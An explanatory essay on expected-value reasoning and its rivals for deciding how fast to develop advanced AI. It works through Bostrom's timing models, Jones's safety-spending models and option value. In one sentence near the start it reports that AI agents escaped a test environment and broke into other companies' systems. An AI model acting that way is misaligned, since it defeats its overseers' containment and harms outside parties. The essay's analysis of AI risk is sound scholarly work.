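# Expected value and its rivals in decisions about transformative technology

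## The choice, the expected-value rule and an example

The expected-value rule is a way of choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the largest total. Economists and policy analysts use a closely related rule as their standard approach to both everyday and catastrophic risks. Philosophers disagree about whether the expected-value rule also suits irreversible decisions. Advanced AI has made this a practical question, because people now have to decide whether, when and how fast to build a technology that could permanently change civilisation or end it.

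In late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wanted "the option to buy time", but Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a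 test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

About a week after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, sketched four ways for the US government to slow its AI companies down. The government would still have to decide whether to use them, and for how long. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI might cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the chance of disaster, if researchers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). He concludes that companies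 should slow down. Someone who accepted both claims could still disagree with that conclusion, depending on how many people would die of those diseases during the delay and how large the risk was to begin with. The expected-value rule uses numbers to compare the benefits of a delay with its harms.

### What makes the choice unusual

A transformative technology is one that could change human civilisation at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A change is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or would demand more than people could bear, and human extinction is the clearest example.

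Delay has irreversible effects too, though these are easier to overlook. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that AI far beyond human ability might have saved many of them. He thinks building such a system is like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. His analogy makes the large assumption that a successful operation would deliver the cure. Still, ending a policy of waiting would not bring back the people who died while it lasted.

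### Expected value and expected utility

Written out, the expected value of an option with n possible outcomes is

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome if the chooser takes that option, and each v is the outcome's value: dollars, lives, years of life, or whatever the chooser has decided to count. Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of values. Utilities are numbers that need not rise in proportion to the amount of good.

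Daniel Bernoulli explained in 1738 why someone might calculate expected value in utility instead of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells his example. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, so everyone should buy it if only expected money matters. Bernoulli thought it sensible for a rich man to buy the ticket and foolish for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. If we replace ducats with utilities that rise more slowly as wealth grows, buying has the higher expected utility for the rich man and not buying has the higher expected utility for the pauper.

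The rule's advice depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. The same article gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet counts as 0, staying dry with an umbrella as 5, and staying dry without one as 10, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the rule now favors leaving it. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs to explain where the numbers come from.

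### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

One old argument for maximising expected value is that over thousands of bets, good and bad luck roughly cancel, so the person who follows the rule ends up ahead. This is a good argument for an insurer, but it gives little support for applying the rule to a choice that people make only once and that could lead to human extinction.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern offered an argument in 1944 that does not depend on repetition. They started from a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities, and imposed four conditions, or axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out with the main doubts about each. In plain words:

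- Completeness. Given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. This sounds harmless until the goods differ in kind. Is it better for two more people to learn to read, or for two more people to live to sixty? Some philosophers think a reasonable person may have no answer.
- Transitivity. If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Somebody whose preferences run in a circle would swap A for B, B for C, and then pay to get A back, ending up where they started with less money.
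- Continuity. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that no outcome is so terrible that a small enough chance of it could never be worth running for a modest gain. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, yet the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.
- Independence. If B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B or else some third thing is at least as good as a gamble that gives A or else that same third thing, with the same odds. Whatever two options have in common should drop out of the comparison.

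The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero point and unit of the utilities are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the preferences determine everything else about them.

For example, suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. We then offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the person has no preference between Bangkok and the lottery. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

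That 0.75 records only which gambles the person would accept. The theorem does not establish that Bangkok contains three quarters as much good as Cardiff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes two views of what utility is. Some theorists believe it tracks a real quantity, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, while others treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. The theorem is compatible with both views. So a person can obey every axiom, agree that a life of 1,400 years holds 35 times as much good as a life of 40, and still give it only a slightly higher utility. The expected-value rule requires a further premise, that utility should rise in proportion to the amount of good, and that premise needs a separate argument.

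The theorem also provides no way to add up different people's utilities when a choice affects everybody, because those utilities have no common unit. Two people may rank the three cities identically and be indifferent at the same odds, even though one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. A government setting the pace of AI therefore has to take a common measure from somewhere else, and years of life are one candidate.

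The theorem shows that anyone whose considered preferences cannot be represented by expected utility has to reject at least one of the four axioms. They should be ready to say which one. For example, those who hold that no chance of extinction is acceptable for any ordinary gain are rejecting continuity.

### Known risk and deep uncertainty

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory assumes that the probabilities are known, but in most real choices they are not. Since the economist Frank Knight's work in 1921, theorists have called the first case risk and the second uncertainty. Leonard Savage extended the theory to uncertainty in 1954. He showed that a person whose preferences meet a longer list of axioms acts as if they had a definite probability for every event. The axioms require only that the person be consistent, so these probabilities can still be badly wrong.

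Uncertainty also varies in depth. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a scale on which people at one level can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how probable any of them is. At a deeper level, they lack a sound basis even for listing the outcomes, and at the deepest, they are unaware of their own ignorance. Deep uncertainty means that the evidence does not single out one set of probabilities, or even a full list of outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also applies the term to cases where experts or the people affected cannot agree on how to value the outcomes.

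A roulette wheel is a case of risk, because the odds are known. A mountaineer with good weather records for the region knows the odds less well, because she must judge whether the records apply to this peak on this day. The odds are much less certain for superintelligence, since there are no past launches from which to calculate a failure rate. People still state probabilities of an AI catastrophe, which is legitimate, since many expected-utility theorists take a probability to be simply a degree of belief. But two well-informed people can look at the same evidence, report 5% and 50%, and reach opposite decisions by applying the same rule.

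### A standard and a procedure

Some of the disagreement over expected value arises because people use the term for both a standard for judging whether a choice is right and a procedure for making the choice. A commuter's standard might be the quickest route to work, and her procedure might be to take the motorway every day without checking the traffic, because checking takes time and the forecasts are poor. Similarly, someone can consistently believe that the best pace for AI is the one with the highest expected value and refuse to let a committee set that pace by multiplying guessed probabilities by guessed values.

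Research on deep uncertainty has produced both decision procedures and standards that rival expected value. Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, runs a computer model through a very large number of possible futures to find out where each strategy fails. Its developers have written that it lays out the trade-offs for people to consider rather than picking the best strategy, so an expected-value maximiser could use it as a procedure. But as Mogensen and Thorstad note, researchers in the same field also recommend choosing whatever performs reasonably well across a wide range of plausible futures, which is a rival standard. A rule that is flawed as a standard may still be useful as a procedure. For example, critics have found awkward consequences in a theory that puts avoiding catastrophe strictly ahead of every other good, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on decision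 theory suggests that it may still help people with limited information or limited capacity to calculate.

An objection to expected value can therefore be to the calculation as a procedure or to the standard behind it. If critics say that nobody can estimate these probabilities, they are criticizing the procedure, and a defender can reply that the goal is still right. Better data will not answer critics who say that expected value would be wrong even with perfect estimates, because they reject the standard itself.

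### Three options and three states

A small example shows where the rules differ. Its probabilities are illustrative, not forecasts. There are three options: build the technology now, build it in ten years, or never build it. The world could be in any of three states, and nobody knows which. In state A, building is catastrophic whenever it happens. In state B, it is catastrophic now but safe in ten years, because safety work done in the meantime succeeds. In state C, it is safe at any time.

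| Option | State A (5%): always catastrophic | State B (15%): catastrophic only if built now | State C (80%): safe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 35 | 28 |
| Wait ten years | 0 | 27 | 27 | 25.65 |
| Never build | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs are multiples of the ordinary remaining life of people alive today, so never building superintelligence scores 1 in every state. Bostrom's timing model puts average remaining life at 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, which gives the payoff of 35. The 1,400-year figure assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A catastrophe kills everyone and scores 0.

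The 27 is the 35 reduced to account for people who die during the wait. If the yearly death rate is constant, a 40-year average implies a rate of one in forty. At that rate about 78% of people survive ten years, and 78% of 35 is roughly 27. This leaves out the years people live while they wait, worth about 0.2 on this scale. Including them would raise the expected value of waiting to about 25.9 but would not change the order.

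Building now is worth 35 in state C and nothing in the other states, so its expected value is 0.80 × 35 = 28. Waiting is worth 27 in both B and C, so its expected value is 0.95 × 27 = 25.65. Under the expected-value rule, the right choice is to build now, even though this carries a 20% chance of killing everyone, compared with 5% for waiting. Waiting gains 27 in state B, where the delay is necessary to save people, but B has a probability of only 15%, so the expected gain is 4.05. Waiting loses 8 in state C, where people die during a needless delay, and C has a probability of 80%, so the expected loss is 6.4, which is larger than the gain.

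The result is close and depends on the death rate. The example's constant rate implies that 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 620 million over that period, or about 8%. With 8%, the payoff of waiting in states B and C would be about 32, and waiting would have the higher expected value, at above 30. The example keeps the constant rate because it fits the 40-year average and makes the arithmetic easy, but the "build now" result is not a finding about AI.

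The table makes three other simplifications that matter. It treats a life 35 times as long as 35 times as good, which is the premise that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is called a person-affecting view; an impersonal view would also count everyone who might come to exist. It also defines "wait" as building in ten years regardless of what people have learned by then, so it gives no credit to waiting for anything they might discover in the meantime.

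Critics of the rule would mostly object to how it uses the table, whatever the numbers are. Some hold that a one-in-five chance of losing everything deserves more weight than its probability alone gives it, so a reasonable person could wait even though waiting has the lower expected value. Others point out that under the rule a tiny chance of a large enough payoff outweighs any certain good, which few people can accept once they see what it implies. Another objection is that the calculation needs a probability for state B, and nobody can justify 15% when the evidence fits 5% or 40% about as well. Some critics object on moral grounds that the people who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to the gamble, and that adding up everyone's gains and losses ignores any right they have to refuse it. Finally, the people best placed to fill in the table often stand to profit from one of the answers.

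## What expected-value models say about the pace of AI

In the example, building now beat waiting by 28 to 25.65, but the table counted only people already alive. *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known case for also counting people who could live in the future. A civilisation that spread through space could support vast numbers of people, so each year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Stars last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would use up almost none of the available time, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

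On this impersonal view, the deaths during a ten-year wait are still bad but are a tiny part of what is at stake. Waiting then scores about 35 in states B and C instead of 27, where 35 is the value of a whole future that goes well. Its expected value becomes 0.95 × 35 = 33.25, against 28 for building now, so the same rule and probabilities now favor waiting. Other dangers could destroy humanity during those ten years, but their combined probability would have to exceed about 16% for building now to have the higher expected value again. The score of 1 for never building would also need revising, since a civilisation without superintelligence might still last a very long time.

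### Now or never

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone and otherwise raises average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, it increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

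which holds for any x below about 97%. He also gives a general version that allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved hard to stop, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. So two people who both want to maximise expected years of life could disagree about a launch with a 50% risk because they disagree about how far medicine would extend life.

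### How long to wait

The 97% limit applies only if the alternative is never. Once people can launch later, they have to ask whether another year of waiting is worth its cost. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, and that people go on dying at the ordinary rate in the meantime. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls, the expected years of life from launching at time t are

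E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the share of people who survive until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the long life that follows. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year removes 5 percentage points of risk. About 2.5% of people die because of the wait, but only half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10%, waiting another year removes only 1 point of risk and the loss is about 2.25 points, so launching is better. The gain and loss from waiting are equal at a risk of about 19%.

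The table below gives the launch threshold for several rates of safety progress, along with Bostrom's best delays for three levels of initial risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
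| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the column for a 50% initial risk, both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, it removes most of the risk within a couple of years. The longest delays come at intermediate speeds, where safety work keeps reducing the risk enough to justify waiting but takes a long time to do so. Pessimism about alignment research can therefore be an argument for hurrying, at least for someone who counts only existing people and thinks launching is worth the risk at all.

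The formula also shows that the rule can reject a long pause and still favor a short one, an option the example left out. Suppose the risk falls smoothly by about 13% a year, from 20% now to 5% in ten years, instead of disappearing all at once in state B. The best delay is then a little over two years, when the risk is about 15%. It scores roughly 28.3, slightly more than building now and clearly more than waiting the full ten years.

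The impersonal view changes only one term in the formula. The risk of waiting becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation, instead of the rate at which individuals die. Binder (2021) analysed this version in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts AI risk by a tenth each year, the launch threshold falls from 19% to about 1%, and someone starting from a 20% risk should wait around 29 years instead of eight months. The threshold rises with the background danger, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, and that giving them better safety techniques might not reduce the total risk, since it could make them willing to launch sooner.

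### Discounting and diminishing returns

The calculations so far count a year of life in the year 3000 the same as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom tests the effect of this with a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years shrink to about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. If the risk is 50% and safety work makes no progress, it becomes best never to launch.

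Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants the improvement soon. In one example, the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If the quality of life stays the same, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life would be twice as good, the same increase shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. Whether impatience favors caution therefore depends on how good life after the launch would be.

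Another adjustment is to give extra years of life diminishing value, as Bernoulli did with money, which is one form of risk aversion. Bostrom uses the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where x is the number of years, adjusted for quality and discounting, and γ is the curvature. A curvature of zero gives back the ordinary expected-value rule. Estimates from health economics imply a curvature between about 0.15 and 0.35, and Bostrom's main figure is 0.26. Ignoring discounting, this makes 1,400 years about 14 times as good as 40. The effect on timing is moderate. In his model with doubled quality of life and 3% discounting, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year goes from 6.7 years to 8.4.

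In the example, even this moderate change nearly eliminates building's lead over waiting. With a curvature of 0.26, building scores 11.1 and waiting 10.9. At 0.35, which is still within the range of the estimates, waiting scores slightly higher.

I would not put much weight on that reversal, because the 27 in the table averages together people who survive the wait and get 35 with people who die first. Someone who waits ten years has a 78% chance of surviving that long and then a 95% chance of a safe launch, or about 74% overall, compared with 80% for building now. If we ignore the few years people live before the launch, both options are gambles on the same prize, so the one with the higher chance is better however sharply returns diminish. Bostrom's formulas also apply the curve to averages, so his risk-averse delays are probably longer than a cautious individual would choose.

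### Moving fast, then pausing

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic because researchers may learn much more once they can study the system they are worried about, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. Bostrom therefore divides the timeline at the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for AI with at least broadly human-level abilities, could first be deployed. In his model, risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before that point. Afterwards it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on.

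The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away by default, the initial risk is 50%, and safety work before AGI reduces the risk by 5% a year. If the developers cannot speed up AGI's arrival, they should pause for 1.3 years once they have it. If they can, they should skip the five years altogether and still pause for 1.3 years. With these numbers, the 1.3 years after AGI arrives reduce the risk by almost half, while the five years before it reduce the risk by less than a quarter.

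The pauses depend heavily on the schedule he assumed. Many of his results are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, which are the points where one phase ends and a slower one begins. In the model, people should pause while safety progress is unusually fast, but the model provides no evidence that such a burst will happen. The argument for rushing to AGI is much weaker if the most useful safety work requires theory that researchers could develop beforehand, or if nobody can safely study a system that powerful.

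The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If medicine reduced that rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old without AGI's help, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, even with a 3% discount rate. These figures assume that AGI is already available and that the initial risk is 50%. A war or an engineered pandemic made possible by nearly completed AI would raise the death rate and shorten the best pause. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, since new medicines take years to test and distribute.

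In another version, the developers do not know how dangerous their system is. They start by treating seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly, but the tests are not good for distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. The developers use the results to decide whether to launch or keep waiting, which is a simple case of learning before an irreversible step.

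Testing raised expected utility in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but it did not always make the developers more cautious. In one scenario it lengthened the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another it shortened the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raised the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results allowed earlier launches. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

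### Growth and safety spending

Economists have built similar models in which the main benefit is wealth. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), by Charles Jones of Stanford, considers how many years to run an advanced AI that makes consumption grow quickly but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The economist Danial Lashkari gives a stopping rule in his slides on Jones's later work, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (dated 2023, which must be a mistake, since they discuss a 2025 paper). People should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that value is ten.

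On Lashkari's figures, a year of life is initially worth about six years of consumption. As people get richer, staying alive to enjoy what they already have becomes more valuable. How soon they should stop developing AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility).

| Curvature of utility in consumption | Years of running AI | Total risk of extinction | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's |
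|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 55 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.3 |

With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable if it makes people 55 times richer. With a curvature of 2, utility has an upper limit, and people should stop after less than five years. Both values are common assumptions in economics, and such a small difference does not usually matter this much.

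The cautious results depend on AI delivering only wealth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes the earlier paper's surprising finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. A third car adds little to a rich person's life, but extra decades give them more time to enjoy everything they own. This is also why Bostrom's results are less sensitive to risk aversion. He applies curvature to years of life instead of consumption, and his curvature is much lower.

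The 2025 paper assumes that AI is coming and examines how much to spend on making it safer. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). Spread over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

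Even if people would pay $100,000 to remove a risk, spending that much isn't justified if it would barely reduce the risk, so Jones adds assumptions about how effective safety spending is. In his main case, half of a 1% extinction risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the total risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he ran ten million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

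These results give no weight to future generations. When Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, spending in the main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The case for a large safety budget therefore does not depend on the huge future populations in *Astronomical Waste*, though even a little concern for future people strengthens it considerably.

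Jones treats spending on safety as separate from the pace of AI development. Lashkari questions this, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI companies build their systems. For example, a safety rule that makes them test each model for six months also delays them. If it is reasonable to spend 5% of GDP on safety, it could also be reasonable to give up some growth by moving more slowly, provided the slowdown reduces the risk at least as much as spending the same amount on research would.

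Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), compare scenarios ranging from extinction to extreme abundance. They find that someone maximising expected welfare would devote substantial resources to reducing extinction risk, even when its probability is low, and in some cases would prefer that nobody build transformative AI. Bostrom, who also maximises a form of expected utility, instead advises moving quickly towards AGI.

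### Objections and replies

Besides future generations, Bostrom explicitly sets aside digital minds that might have moral status, the possibility that we live in a simulation, infinite ethics and other considerations that he calls "arcane" but still regards as important. He also says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. A real pause could come too early, drive the work into secret military programs, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, progress could be dangerously abrupt when the pause ended.

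In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom is not satisfied with these caveats. He thinks politicians and AI executives will treat the results as recommendations, and that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He also objects that the models include people's well-being but mostly ignore their preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. His other main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent.

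Bostrom replied to some similar criticisms from other readers by saying that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that philosophers can learn from working out what each part implies. He added that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. I think this is a good defence of doing the analysis, but a weak defence of basing practical advice on it. Someone who gives future people only a small share of their concern could still reach a very different answer, because so many of them are at stake.

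One reader suggested testing this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the version of the example where risk falls smoothly from 20% to 5% over ten years, the best delay for existing people is a little over two years. Giving up a tenth of the resulting life expectancy would allow a delay of more than eleven years and reduce the risk at launch from about 15% to 4%. Existing people lose little at first by waiting longer than is best for them, and the extra safety is worth a great deal to everyone who comes later.

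Another critic focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could instead be the expected fraction of the population that dies. In the now-or-never model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. The first may be even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model's inequality shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show which risks are acceptable. He also said that there may be a moral difference between actively killing people and allowing a technology to develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies are reasonable, but they all rely on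 considerations that a sum of expected life-years leaves out.

The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Some readers worried that a badly controlled superintelligence, or a small group in control of an obedient one, could keep people alive in misery. In the example, a catastrophe scores 0. If it scored below about −16, meaning suffering more than sixteen times as bad as the rest of an ordinary life is good, waiting would score higher than building now, even for someone who counts only existing people.

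Several readers argued that better medicine, perhaps developed with narrower AI, might save many of the people whom Bostrom counts as lost during a delay. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. In his paper, he calculates what would happen if death rates fell, but does not estimate how likely that is. Such an estimate could matter as much as the rate of safety progress, since the case for hurrying depends on how many people would otherwise die.

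Another objection is that the probability of catastrophe isn't fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with set odds. He thinks people can make the risks very small, though never zero, if they make the right choices.

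This is a fair criticism of the now-or-never inequality, where x is given. It applies less to the timing models, in which the risk falls as safety work proceeds, and hardly at all to Jones's spending model, where the size of the risk depends on what people do about it. An expected-value maximiser can accept Amodei's point by listing more options, such as building carefully now and building carelessly now. In the example, waiting becomes better than building now if the avoidable risk in state B rises from 15% to more than about 22%, with state A still at 5%. A careless race between companies could raise the risk that far, but the case for building now could also become much stronger if the work is done carefully.

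Amodei's point also matters for his own proposal to slow down. If the odds were fixed and the whole 20% risk lay in state A, where building is catastrophic at any time, waiting ten years would score 0.8 × 27 = 21.6, compared with 28 for building now. For the people alive today, a delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to improve the odds.

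## Waiting to learn before an irreversible step

In the 1970s, economists studied whether to develop wilderness that nobody could later restore. They found that irreversibility is a reason to wait, but only if people can expect to learn something useful in the meantime. Extinction is a more serious version of the same problem. Many people think the expected-value rule works only for choices that can be corrected, so it seems reckless to use the rule to decide whether to risk extinction.

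In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) used the term quasi-option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open while waiting to learn more. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Most economists now call it option value.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology will turn out to be worth either +10 or −6, with equal chances, and nobody can dismantle it once it exists. Building it now has an expected value of

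0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2

The builders could instead wait one period, find out which it is, and build only if the news is good. If a payoff next period counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today, waiting is worth

0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5

So the builders should wait. But if they would learn nothing by waiting, they would face the same gamble one period later, worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 rather than 2, and they should build now. Building is equally irreversible in both versions, so the case for delay depends entirely on what the builders would learn.

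The option value here is 4.5 − 1.8 = 2.7, the discounted benefit of a 50% chance to avoid losing 6. It would disappear if people could undo a bad technology without loss, because they could then build now and still change their minds. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as three conditions for option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B is the uncertain payoff of building later and N is the payoff of not building, then, leaving out discounting,

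option value = E[max(B, N)] − max(E[B], E[N])

where E means the expected value. The first term is the average result of choosing after the truth is out, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. Option value can't be negative, because someone who knows the truth can always make the choice they would have made without it. The formula also doesn't require any risk aversion, so an ordinary expected-value maximiser should take option value into account. The mistake is to replace an uncertain future with its average and then choose as if nobody will learn anything. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done this, himself included. Irreversibility is therefore a good objection to a careless calculation, but not to expected value as a standard.

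A positive option value doesn't always make waiting the best choice. Suppose that whoever builds now also earns 3 that a later builder would miss. Building now is then worth 5 and waiting is worth 4.5, so building now is better even though the option value is still 2.7. Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to correct another economist who had confused a positive option value with waiting being the best choice. They quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that irreversibility serves to "reduce the benefits" of acting, which people then weigh against the costs as usual.

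Evidence gained by waiting must also be reliable enough to change the decision. Suppose the waiting period ends with a test that can be wrong. If the test is right less than 62.5% of the time, the builders should go ahead even after a bad result, so the test has no value and waiting is still worth 1.8. Waiting is better than building now only if the test is right at least 65% of the time. A pause that produces weak evidence can therefore incur the full loss from delay without improving the decision.

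### What learning is worth in the main example

In the three-state example, "wait" meant building after ten years regardless of what anyone had discovered. Suppose that research could instead reveal which state the world is in. People would then build immediately in state C, wait the full ten years in state B and never build in state A. If the research took no time, this plan would score

0.80 × 35 + 0.15 × 27 + 0.05 × 1 = 32.1

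compared with 28 for building now. But while the research goes on, people die who would have lived in state C. Its advantage shrinks each year and is gone after a little over six years. If the research took the full ten years, the plan would score only 25.7. So the expected-value rule rejected a ten-year wait, but with the same probabilities it supports a pause of a few years to find out whether building is safe.

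Almost all the benefit comes from state B, where the research prevents a catastrophe and people still get the technology later. Discovering that the state is A adds only 0.05, because never building the technology scores just 1 in the table. On the impersonal view, this discovery could be worth far more.

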